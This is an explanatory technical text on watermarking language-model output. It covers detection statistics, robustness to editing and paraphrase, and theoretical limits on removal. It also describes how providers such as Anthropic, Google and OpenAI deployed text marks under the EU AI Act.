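Tsur and colleagues describe watermarks with a common mathematical model. The key and context select one of many equally likely keyed values, and a table lists a score for each pair of token and keyed value. The software must maximize the average score while keeping each token's overall probability unchanged. This is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops for the most profit. The keyed values are warehouses that each supply an equal amount of probability, the tokens are shops where each token v must receive p_v, and the score is the profit on a shipment.

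Suppose "grey" has probability 0.75 and "overcast" 0.25, and there are two equally likely keyed values, A and B. Under A, "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, and under B the scores are reversed. The best plan is to always write "grey" under A and choose evenly between the words under B. "Overcast" still appears a quarter of the time, but the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

If scores can only be 0 or 1, the gain depends on how often two tokens have different scores. When the leading token has probability λ, with λ at least one half, the average score rises in the worst case by (1 − λ) times the share of keyed values on which the two tokens differ. A good table therefore makes every pair of tokens differ as often as possible, which is also a goal in designing error-correcting codes. A classical bound from coding theory limits the share to m/(2(m − 1)) for m tokens, which is barely more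 than one half for a real vocabulary. SimplexWater takes its table from simplex codes, which reach this bound, so no other scheme with scores of 0 and 1 does better in the worst case.

The limit is still low. With λ = 0.9, the average score rises by only 0.05, a tenth of its standard deviation in unmarked text. Continuous scores can do better. Tsur and colleagues prove that if the table's entries are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, the optimal plan approaches the Gumbel-max rule as the number of keyed values grows. For a token with probability 0.9 and one alternative, the average gain is then about a quarter of a standard deviation, so detection takes roughly a sixth as much text.

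HeavyWater replaces the Gumbel distribution with one that produces extreme values more often. In the same example, the optimal plan selects the alternative token for the tenth of keyed values where its score exceeds the leading token's by the most. The gain is largest when those differences are extreme compared with ordinary variation, as they are under a heavy-tailed distribution. Lattimore's power-law score also relies on rare tokens with extreme keyed numbers, but it changes only the detector, while HeavyWater also changes how tokens are chosen. Tsur and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve, worked best in practice.

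They tested both schemes on financial questions and computer code with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. On code from Llama2-7B, replacing a green list with one of the new schemes, while deriving the keyed values in the same way, increased −log₁₀ of the p-value by up to 250 per cent, which would turn a p-value of 10^(−2) into 10^(−7). HeavyWater also gave lower p-values than the Gumbel-max rule and a 15-round SynthID-Text tournament without changing the average probabilities. On financial questions with Llama2-7B, the two new schemes needed the fewest tokens to reach a p-value of 10^(−3).

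HeavyWater's smallest p-values should be treated with some caution. Tsur and colleagues calculate them from a bell curve, which they found very accurate for 300 tokens. But a heavy-tailed score makes extreme totals more common in unmarked text than they would be under a bell curve, so a strict threshold should be set by simulation. Generation is also more complicated than with the Gumbel-max rule, because the software has to solve a transport problem for every token rather than only find a maximum.

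### TextSeal's two keys

Meta's TextSeal keeps the Gumbel-max rule and adds a second key to stop the model from giving identical answers to the same prompt. At each step, the software applies the rule with the second key with probability α and with the first key otherwise. Both keys preserve each token's probability, so choosing between them at random does too. With the default α = 0.1, two runs pick the same key at a given step 82 per cent of the time, but they pick the same keys for ten steps in a row only 14 per cent of the time, so their answers usually diverge early.

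The detector does not know which key produced each token, so it computes Aaronson's score under both keys and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. Sander and colleagues use the ratio of the average excess to its standard deviation to calculate how much using two keys weakens detection. For α = 0.1, this ratio is 91 per cent of its value with a single key, so detection needs about 22 per cent more text. For α = 0.5, it is 71 per cent, which doubles the text needed. Testing the keys separately and combining the results gives at most 90 per cent for α = 0.1 and 50 per cent for α = 0.5. Adding the scores token by token therefore improves most on separate tests when the software uses both keys equally.

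Another method performed about as well. It redraws the chosen token v without the key if the token's keyed number is below τ^(p_v), where τ is a set rate. This happens with probability τ whichever token was chosen, so the tokens' overall probabilities do not change. A fixed cut-off would redraw probable tokens more often than improbable ones. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 would lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.858. The redrawing method was slightly better when detection mattered most, but Sander and colleagues chose the two-key method because it suits faster ways of generating text.

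TextSeal's entropy weighting improved detection for all of these methods. With the compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model, detection took 0.115 milliseconds per token instead of 0.007.

Sander and colleagues also tested the quality of marked text. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote in five languages. A majority preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the rest had no majority preference. On 12 benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B had nearly the same average score with and without the mark. Its score on one coding benchmark fell from 97.0 to 93.3 per cent with the mark, mainly because marked answers left out an import line. But the marked model averaged 97.6 per cent over five keys, compared with 97.1 over five unmarked runs, so the drop seems to reflect one particular key and set of draws.

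### Finding marked passages in a mixed document

A marked paragraph can go undetected inside a long human document, because the unmarked tokens add random variation but no evidence. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with WinMax, a test that searches for the continuous stretch of text with the highest z-score. But searching many stretches also gives unmarked text many chances to score highly.

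TextSeal limits its search to windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on, with each window starting half a length after the previous one of the same size. A document of 8,000 tokens has 486 such windows, compared with about 32 million possible passages. Any marked passage of at least 64 tokens has at least half its length inside one of these windows. The detector multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, which controls the false positive rate of the whole search.

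To detect several separate watermarked passages, the detector combines the best windows and multiplies the resulting p-value by the number of ways it could have chosen them. There are 19 million ways to choose three windows out of 486, and about 220 billion ways to choose five. The detector allows up to five passages, so it also multiplies by five. It then takes the smallest of three p-values, those for the whole document, the best single window and the combination, and multiplies it by three to correct for choosing among them.

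To test this, Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens from Qwen3.5-27B into Wikipedia text. With the tokens kept together, a test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, but the search still gave a p-value below 10^(−4) at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3 per cent of the text was marked. The search also succeeded in 8,000-token documents when they split the 400 tokens into two or three pieces. With five pieces of 80 tokens, it failed because the correction for multiple choices outweighed the evidence.

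Once a document passes the test, TextSeal drops these corrections and uses a moving average of nearby scores to label individual tokens. This gives more precise boundaries, but the guarantee against false positives covers only the document-level decision, so a human-written sentence next to a watermarked one can still be mislabeled.

### Marking text during speculative decoding

Large providers often speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The system keeps the proposals before the first one that fails and replaces that one. This complicates watermarking because a token can come from either of two draws, the draft model's proposal or the replacement.

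Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine speculative sampling with SynthID-Text. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation. The other avoids the slowdown but may weaken the watermark, so it includes a trained scoring function to recover some of the loss. In a test of the faster version, Gemma 2B proposed three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, which accepted a very similar share of them with and without the watermark.

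TextSeal uses its first key for the proposals and its second for the replacements, so the acceptance rate determines how often each key appears. Sander and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3.5 models that draft tokens with their own extra output layers. The models accepted between 29 and 46 per cent of the proposals, and watermarking did not change the rate. Since acceptance varies with the subject of the text, the detector can weight both keys equally. It then works equally well for any mix of the keys, but needs twice as much text as a detector for a single key. In 400-token answers, the watermark was still detectable, with p-values well below the 0.01 threshold.

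### TextSeal and SynthID-Text compared

Sander and colleagues compared the two watermarks on 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B to 1,000 ELI5 questions, at a temperature of 0.8 and with a context length of three. They varied α from 0 to 0.5 in TextSeal and the number of rounds from 2 to 20 in SynthID-Text. At every level of variety between answers, TextSeal gave lower p-values. It also added at most 0.3 per cent to generation time, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 per cent for SynthID-Text with a ten-round tournament.

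The p-values do not show what share of texts would be detected at a fixed threshold. Sander and colleagues report that share only for TextSeal, using short answers from GPT-OSS-20B in five languages. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, TextSeal detected 63 per cent of the answers overall, ranging from 51 per cent in Japanese to 83 per cent in Arabic.

TextSeal's lead over SynthID-Text seems to conflict with Dathathri and colleagues' earlier finding that SynthID-Text beats the Gumbel-max rule. Much of the difference probably comes from the detectors. Dathathri and colleagues used a trained Bayesian detector and tested it on the same kind of question-and-answer text they had developed it on. Sander and colleagues replaced it with a z-test that weights the rounds, while TextSeal's detector used entropy estimates from a second model. They argue that a trained detector cannot guarantee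 a false positive rate and that their own trained detector worked much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also could not reproduce comparable results by following the published specification.

Another set of results from Sander and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write long solutions to mathematical problems, and the median p-value was about 10^(−9) for the plain Gumbel-max rule, 10^(−12) for SynthID-Text and 10^(−27) for TextSeal with entropy weighting. The Gumbel-max solutions were about 30 per cent shorter, which partly explains their higher p-value. TextSeal's two keys cannot explain its lead, since a second key weakens detection. Most of the gain must come from weighting the scores, which the comparison did not do for SynthID-Text.

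## How the mark fares under editing and paraphrase

Before people use a model's text, they often swap words, cut or add sentences, or ask another program to rewrite all of it. These changes can weaken the mark even if nobody intends them to.

### What one changed token does to the scores

A keyed number depends on the token itself and on the k tokens before it. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a token's score remains evidence of the watermark only if the whole run of k + 1 tokens is unchanged. If any of them has changed, the pseudorandom function returns an unrelated number, and the score behaves as it would in unmarked text. Replacing one token spoils up to k + 1 scores, its own and those of the next k tokens.

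If an editor replaces a random fraction e of the tokens, each run of k + 1 tokens stays intact with probability (1 − e)^(k+1). With a quarter of the tokens replaced, 56 per cent of the scores stay informative for k = 1, but only 24 per cent for k = 4.

We can apply this to the earlier text of 200 tokens with a mean score of 1.3. Spoiled scores average 1, so the average total after editing is

200 × (1 + 0.3 × (1 − e)^(k+1))

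The table compares two context lengths at the threshold of 234, which gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detection rates are approximate.

| Tokens replaced | Informative scores, k = 1 | Average total, k = 1 | Detected, k = 1 | Informative scores, k = 4 | Average total, k = 4 | Detected, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 260 | 94% | 100% | 260 | 94% |
| 5% | 90% | 254 | 88% | 77% | 246 | 76% |
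| 10% | 81% | 249 | 80% | 59% | 235 | 52% |
| 25% | 56% | 233.8 | 48% | 24% | 214 | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 215 | 10% | 3% | 202 | under 2% |

The average total falls below the threshold once fewer than 57 per cent of the scores survive. This happens when about 25 per cent of the tokens are replaced for k = 1, 11 per cent for k = 4 and 6 per cent for k = 8. Longer texts can make up for the loss. With a quarter of the tokens replaced, detecting 95 per cent of texts takes about three times as much text as with no replacements for k = 1, and about 16 times as much for k = 4.

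The formula assumes that edits are scattered at random. Real edits often cluster, which does less damage. Rewriting a single 50-token passage in the same 200-token text also replaces a quarter of it, but with k = 4 this spoils only 54 scores. The average total is then 244, still above the threshold.

Deleting a token removes its score and makes the next k scores uninformative, so a remaining token's score stays informative with probability (1 − e)^k. Randomly deleting a quarter of the tokens leaves 150 and lowers the threshold to 180. The average total is then 184 for k = 1 and 164 for k = 4. Insertions leave the same share of the original scores intact, but each new token also adds an uninformative score. Inserting 50 tokens at random places raises the threshold to 288, and the average total is then 295 for k = 1 and 269 for k = 4.

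Human text placed before or after a marked passage spoils at most k scores at the boundary, but it dilutes the signal from the rest. When the 200 marked tokens sit in a document of about 630 tokens, the total score barely reaches the threshold on average, although a local search such as that of Sander and colleagues can still find the passage.

A long context therefore makes a mark fragile. The undetectable scheme of Christ and colleagues uses a very long context, the label at the start of the response, which is about 86 tokens in the weather example. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that changing any token in such a block breaks the mark in the text that depends on it.

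### A secret sequence in place of the context

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the random numbers from a long secret sequence, shared by the provider and the detector, instead of computing them from the text. Each element of the sequence holds one random number for every token in the vocabulary. To write a response, the software starts at a random place in the sequence and uses one element per token, with the same selection rule as before. Replacing a token then spoils only that token's score, so replacing a fraction e of the tokens leaves a fraction 1 − e of the scores intact.

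Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they shift every later token away from its element. If someone deletes the third token, the fourth moves into third place and the detector would match it with the wrong numbers. The detector therefore looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, using a form of edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one string into another. It can pair a token with an element, skip a token that someone may have inserted, or skip an element whose token someone may have deleted. To score an alignment, the detector adds ln(1 − r), which is very negative when r is close to 1, for each pairing and a fixed amount for each skip. It tries every starting place in the sequence and picks the alignment with the lowest score.

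Searching so many alignments also produces good matches by chance. To account for this, the detector repeats the search with freshly drawn random sequences. If 4 of 999 fresh sequences fit the text at least as well as the secret one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Lowering the penalty for skips makes the detector more tolerant of editing, up to a point, but also gives the fresh sequences more ways to fit the text.

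The main tests used two models that simply continue a text, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, with a secret sequence of 256 elements. In passages of only 35 tokens, the mark remained detectable at a p-value of 0.01 after random edits to between 40 and 50 per cent of the tokens. These results are medians over 500 passages, so they show only that at least half the passages passed. Edit distance made little difference when tokens were replaced, but it helped greatly with insertions and deletions.

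Kuditipudi and colleagues also translated passages into French or Russian and back. The mark was still detectable in passages of about 50 tokens or more, partly because the translations often kept much of the original wording. Translating through Russian weakened the mark more, and only the edit-distance detector still reached a p-value below 0.05. The translation programs dated from around 2020, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

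Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, was much harder to mark because its text has low entropy. One minus the average probability of the chosen tokens was 0.28 for Alpaca, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.67 for OPT. Alpaca wrote responses to 200 instructions, with a median length of about 100 tokens, and the detector found the mark in about a quarter of them at a p-value of 0.01 before any editing. Translation reduced detection further.

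The secret sequence is finite, so it eventually repeats. A response no longer than the sequence keeps its original probability, averaged over random sequences. But a sequence of 256 elements has only 256 starting places, so a prompt can have at most 256 different responses, and after about 20 requests two will probably share a starting place. To make T responses of m tokens look jointly like ordinary output, the sequence must be longer than about m × T² elements. Ten responses of 100 tokens require about 10,000 elements, and the edit-distance search for a sequence of that length took 3.2 seconds on a laptop.

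Search time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Generating a million responses of 100 tokens without reuse would require 10^14 elements, and the same search would take about a thousand years. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept some reuse instead and report that they noticed no effects even with 256 elements. They recommend the edit-distance detector where robustness matters, such as for homework, and a faster related scheme for scanning large collections of text.

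### A test for partly spoiled text

A provider that keeps the ordinary Gumbel-max rule can still change the detector. Aaronson's sum gives scores spoiled by editing the same weight as informative ones, because the detector cannot distinguish them. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 400-token passages from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, existing detectors found 87.8 per cent of the unedited passages, and 64.7 per cent after synonyms had replaced 5 per cent of the tokens. Detection fell to 30.2 per cent when the edits targeted the 5 per cent of tokens with the strongest evidence, but choosing those tokens requires the secret key.

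Their alternative is a truncated goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole set of keyed numbers with an even spread. In a text of 400 unmarked tokens, about 20 keyed numbers should exceed 0.95, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If 35 do, the excess is 3.4 standard deviations. The test makes this comparison at every possible cut-off and keeps the largest departure. One version measures the excess in standard deviations, as here, and others use related measures of distance. The threshold comes from simulations on random numbers, so it allows for the many cut-offs tried.

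The test is called "truncated" because it counts only an excess of high keyed numbers and excludes cut-offs so extreme that one or two tokens would decide the result. Without the second restriction, unmarked texts would occasionally produce enormous values by chance, so the threshold would have to be much higher.

Li and colleagues prove that this test can detect much fainter marks than a sum of scores can. In a text of n tokens, let the share of scores that remain informative be n^(−a), and let the total probability of all tokens except the most probable one be n^(−b). As n grows, detection is possible when b + 2a is below 1 and impossible when it is above 1. The truncated test works whenever b + 2a is below 1 and does not require a or b as inputs. Sums of nearly any fixed score work only when a + b is below one half.

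With 10,000 tokens and b = 0.4, the most probable token has a probability of about 0.975 at each step. The boundary is then a surviving share of about 6 per cent for the truncated test and about 40 per cent for sums. These figures are limits for very long texts and leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap between the tests than to any one case. No test based on the keyed numbers can work if the surviving share is well below 1/√n, which is 1 per cent here, however much entropy the text has.

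The measured gains are more modest and depend on temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, summed scores missed about 60 per cent of unedited 400-token passages, while the best version of the truncated test missed about 30 per cent. The truncated test also did best after random edits at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.7 it missed slightly more texts than Aaronson's score, by an average of 2 percentage points. After translation into French and back, it was again clearly better at low temperatures, with little difference at high ones.

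Another experiment measured how much editing was needed to stop the detector from finding the mark in a poem, averaged over 100 poems that OPT-1.3B was asked to recite. The context length was five tokens.

| Random edit | Truncated test | Aaronson's score | Sum of ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 39.5% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| Insertion | 45.6% | 44.1% | 26.5% |
| Deletion | 42.7% | 41.9% | 23.2% |

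The truncated test tolerated at most 1.5 percentage points more editing than Aaronson's score, so it is most useful for predictable text, where that score has little evidence to draw on. Its extra detection power does not appear to come from flagging more human writing, since the false positive rates on 5,000 human web texts stayed between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent.

### Detection after paraphrase and translation

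Paraphrasing changes many tokens at once, reorders phrases and leaves some stretches untouched. Because the token replacements are not random, the survival formula can only suggest what will happen. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMark*, measured how several marks fare under paraphrase. PMark itself is a mark on the meaning of sentences. It has two versions, only one of which needs the language model for detection.

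The table gives the percentage of texts detected at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Mistral-7B wrote the texts at a temperature of 0.7. Texts with token-level marks had up to 256 tokens, and PMark texts had up to 12 sentences. All columns except the last use prompts from a collection of book summaries. Llama-3.1-8B did the translation, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts sentence by sentence.

| Mark | Unedited | 30% of words deleted | 30% replaced by synonyms | Into Spanish and back | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Rewritten by GPT-3.5, web text |
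|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 99.6 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 100 | 63.4 | 53.2 | 95.8 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Green list | 100 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 93.0 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
| PMark, detector with model | 100 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| PMark, detector without model | 99.4 | 78.9 | 84.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.0 |

The Gumbel-max watermark remained detectable after heavy random editing, but not in most texts rewritten by a chatbot. Two smaller paraphrasing programs left between 66 and 79 per cent of its texts detectable. The ranking of the token-level marks may partly reflect their different context lengths, which strongly affect survival according to the survival formula. Implementation details clearly matter, since detection of another version of Aaronson's scheme in the same study fell to 10.4 and 17.4 per cent after the GPT-3.5 rewrites.

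The translation column looks too favourable, and Huo and colleagues warn that this test can be biased and unstable. Their results for the older model OPT-1.3B on book summaries are also hard to interpret, because randomly deleting one word in twenty reduced detection of the green-list mark from 100 to 1.2 per cent. Such a light edit leaves most scores intact, so the cause probably lies in those texts or in the test.

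GPT-3.5 is an old model, and stronger ones may rewrite text more thoroughly. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to paraphrase text and GPT-5-nano to translate it into Chinese and back. The watermark was related to the green list but adapted to models that can fill in tokens in any order. Both paraphrase and translation made it harder to detect, but detection recovered as the texts became longer, as expected if a paraphrase leaves some scores intact.

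A detection rate for paraphrased text needs a false positive rate measured on unmarked text paraphrased the same way. Researchers often set the threshold on unmarked text that has not been paraphrased, then apply it to paraphrased marked text. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that paraphrase or translation may also change the scores of unmarked text, so its detection rates on the altered text may not correspond to the stated false positive rates of 1 or 5 per cent. This problem is smaller for the Gumbel-max rule, because the keyed numbers of unmarked text remain evenly spread after paraphrase, apart from repeats.

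### Marking the meaning of sentences

If a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, a mark on the meaning should survive it. Such marks rely on an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. We can think of the list as a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In PMark, which Huo and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, the key is a set of secret bits, and the choice of each sentence depends on them:

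1. The model writes 64 possible next sentences.
2. The software measures how closely each sentence's embedding points along a fixed direction, and ranks the sentences by the result.
3. A secret bit determines whether to keep the upper half or the lower half.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for three more directions at right angles to the earlier ones, which leaves four sentences.
5. It picks one of the four at random and continues from there.

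Each halving keeps a given sentence with probability one half, so all 64 sentences are equally likely to be written, averaged over random bits. The mark is therefore distortion-free for one sentence. It is not distortion-free across many texts, because every response uses the same secret bits.

To check a text, the detector has the model write 64 new candidates for each sentence position and estimates the median of each ranking. It counts how often the actual sentence falls on the side of the median that the secret bit required. A text of 12 sentences gives 48 checks. Unmarked text passes about 24, and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 33 or more if the checks were independent. A paraphrase may push a sentence just across the median, so the detector gives partial credit for near misses.

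The other version needs neither the model nor the prompt for detection. Embeddings are usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the software treats zero as the middle of every ranking and writes the candidate that matches the most secret bits. This changes the model's probabilities when the true middle is not zero. Huo and colleagues prove a limit on the change for a single direction and report that the change was small in practice.

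Both versions kept more than 90 per cent of texts detectable after sentence-by-sentence paraphrase with Mistral-7B. SemStamp, a meaning-level mark from 2023, reached 76.0 per cent on book summaries and 69.2 per cent on web text after the GPT-3.5 rewrite. SemStamp has fewer checks per text, so changing a few of them has a large effect. Four checks per sentence reduce that problem, but random word deletion still weakens PMark more than it weakens the Gumbel-max rule. This is probably because a sentence missing 30 per cent of its words has a slightly different embedding.

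PMark is also vulnerable to sentence reordering, since each sentence has its own secret bits. Huo and colleagues tested a variant that derives the bits from the meaning of the previous three sentences. GPT-3.5 rewrote whole paragraphs of Mistral-7B's text and could merge and reorder sentences. The detector with the model found 97 per cent of the web texts and 75 per cent of the book summaries. The detector without the model found 42 per cent of the web texts and 77 per cent of the summaries, compared with 38 and 43 per cent for the green list.

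The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. At a common level of detection, PMark generated 16 tokens for each one it published, or 12 in the version without the model. SemStamp generated 99, while the Gumbel-max rule generates only one. Greater robustness also helps forgers, because a mark that survives extensive changes may stay on a text after someone has altered what it says.

### A limit on all watermarks

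Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask whether any watermark could resist every attempt to remove it. They call a watermark strong if nobody with a feasible amount of computation can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to at most a tenth of the words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

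- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a text answers the prompt, at least up to the level of the marked model.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

In the proof, an attacker makes many changes to the text and keeps only those that do not lower its quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the original. The detector then flags it only at its false positive rate, as it would a good answer chosen without the key. The argument applies even if the key is secret and the detector knows the prompt. A provider could catch more of these texts only by wrongly flagging more text that never carried the watermark.

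The attacker can change the meaning of the text. A student hiding the origin of an essay, for example, only needs a version that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. The result therefore covers meaning-level marks such as PMark as well as marks on tokens.

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption about quality by arguing that judging a text is no harder than writing one. The marked model itself could grade the answers, and better models should make better judges. The other assumption is more open to dispute. It fails when a prompt has only one good answer, although no watermark can work there either. Even when there are many good answers, as a watermark requires, an attacker limited to small changes may be unable to get from one to another. For example, two sound designs for a computer program may have no working program between them. Zhang and colleagues reply that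 a change can be of any kind and need not be confined to a few words.

They also tested an attack of this type on three marks in text from Llama2-7B, including that of Kuditipudi and colleagues. The average p-value for that mark rose from below 0.0002 to 0.31. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no preference. The averages for the three marks were between −0.09 and −0.07, a slight preference for the originals. The experiment shows that the assumptions can hold well enough in practice for ordinary prose, but not that they hold for every kind of text. The theorem also does not guarantee that removal will take few changes, because the number needed depends on the prompt.

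Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can help to keep machine text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder, though these watermarks will not stop a determined attacker. Kuditipudi and colleagues similarly aim to make evading detection take about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. That goal becomes harder to meet as unmarked models improve, since an attacker can use one to rewrite the marked text.

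Defenders of watermarks also argue that casual users rarely bother to rewrite a model's text. This is plausible for someone who pastes an answer into an email and has no reason to hide its source, but less so for a student who expects a check, because asking a chatbot for a rewrite takes little work. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often people rewrite a model's text before using it.

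## Text watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's watermark by November 2022 but did not release it. The text watermark it announced for ChatGPT in October 2026 uses a newer method, textGrain. By then Google was already marking Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic had adopted a version of it for Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI acted in response to the EU AI Act, whose marking rule took effect in August 2026.

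### OpenAI's delay and Google's launch

In 2024, Information Age cited the risk that people could get around OpenAI's watermark as a reason for holding it back, and BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* added possible harm to non-English writers. Someone who writes English as a second language may ask ChatGPT to correct a draft, and a watermark could then cast doubt on work that is mostly their own. OpenAI had already withdrawn another detection tool in 2023, a classifier that looked for habits of style, because its accuracy was low.

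A company acting alone would also have had a commercial reason to wait, since customers who disliked the mark could move to an unmarked rival. Google still put SynthID-Text into Gemini, after the live test showed no significant difference in users' ratings. According to Information Age, Google now marks most of the text, images, audio and video its models generate. Gemini's mark attracted much less anger than Claude's did in August 2026, though Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) pointed out that Google seemed to have been doing something similar already.

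### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the AI Act covers providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems and put them on the market. According to the European Commission, they must mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, so that people can detect that AI generated or altered it. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

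The European Commission (2026) explained these requirements in a May study of text marking. Robustness includes resilience to editing, and reliability includes how hard it is to learn and forge the mark. Interoperability is whether one detection approach can feasibly work for every provider and technology. The study also includes accessibility, which is how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result correctly.

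Keyed watermarks interoperate poorly because each company's detector recognises only that company's key. Someone with a text of unknown origin has to try several detectors. If three detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one will flag an unmarked text is about 3 per cent.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems on the market before then had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, sets out how companies can meet it. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, but the rule applies whether or not a company signs. The Commission accepts the Code's measures as adequate for showing compliance. Companies that choose other methods have to prove to national authorities that those methods are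 adequate.

Under the final Code, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and may leave shorter text unmarked, according to the law firm Freshfields. The first draft required internal logging of model outputs "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional. PLMJ, another law firm, describes logging as a complementary measure. Providers therefore don't have to build searchable stores of customers' outputs, which raise privacy problems.

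The 200-token threshold is based only on length, but detection also depends on entropy. A detector using Aaronson's score, for example, misses nearly all marked 200-token texts that are as predictable as "The ball rolls down the hill". A provider can therefore mark a text as the Code requires and still be unable to detect the mark.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) criticises the resulting mismatch in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. A publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a machine-readable mark.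 The Act exempts such proofreading, so Anthropic marks more than it has to.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the company first disclosed the watermark in a help-centre update, without a product announcement, and gave users no way to turn it off. Anthropic published the fuller explanation that Gruber attacked on 14 August. It says the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which chooses tokens through a keyed tournament, but does not give the number of rounds, the context length or the rule for repeated contexts. Without these settings, outsiders cannot calculate how much text the detector needs.

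The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Text from supported models also carries the mark when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic attaches a signed note to the metadata of images and other supported file types. The note is easy to check, but converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove it, whereas a text watermark remains when someone copies and pastes the text.

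Nineteen models now support the text watermark, including every model in the Fable and Mythos families and older ones such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 3. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) if the user changes the temperature, top_k or top_p sampling setting from its default. The top_k setting limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

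Anthropic gives no reason for this. The cause may lie in the software that handles custom settings for those six models, since reduced entropy would not fully explain the warning. A low temperature or a narrow cut-off weakens the mark by reducing entropy, but that would happen with any model, and the warning also covers changes that increase entropy, which should make the mark stronger. A developer who uses one of the six models with an unusual temperature may unintentionally publish unmarked text.

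The watermark is also weaker in low-entropy text, where the next word is predictable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. Factual passages contain many such words and carry a sparser mark. In computer code, Anthropic expects to find the mark mainly where the wording is arbitrary, as in comments. The company writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is necessary. Tournament sampling needs no separate program to identify those places and switch the mark off, because a token that is certain wins under every key.

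### How textGrain works

In August 2026 OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it aimed to extend its marks to more types of content, in line with its commitments under the Code. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. A technical report on textGrain, published at the same time, shows that it uses keyed Gumbel numbers but not the plain Gumbel-max rule, under which the key completely determines the choice between possible tokens.

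With textGrain, the key only shifts the odds. Xiang Li, the report's first author, gave a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in *China Science Daily* (Fan Xiaoli, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 0.7, and the other half lower it to 0.3. The average over keys is still 0.5, so the one-token claim holds. But two runs with the same key and context choose the same word only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without a watermark and 100 per cent under the Gumbel-max rule.

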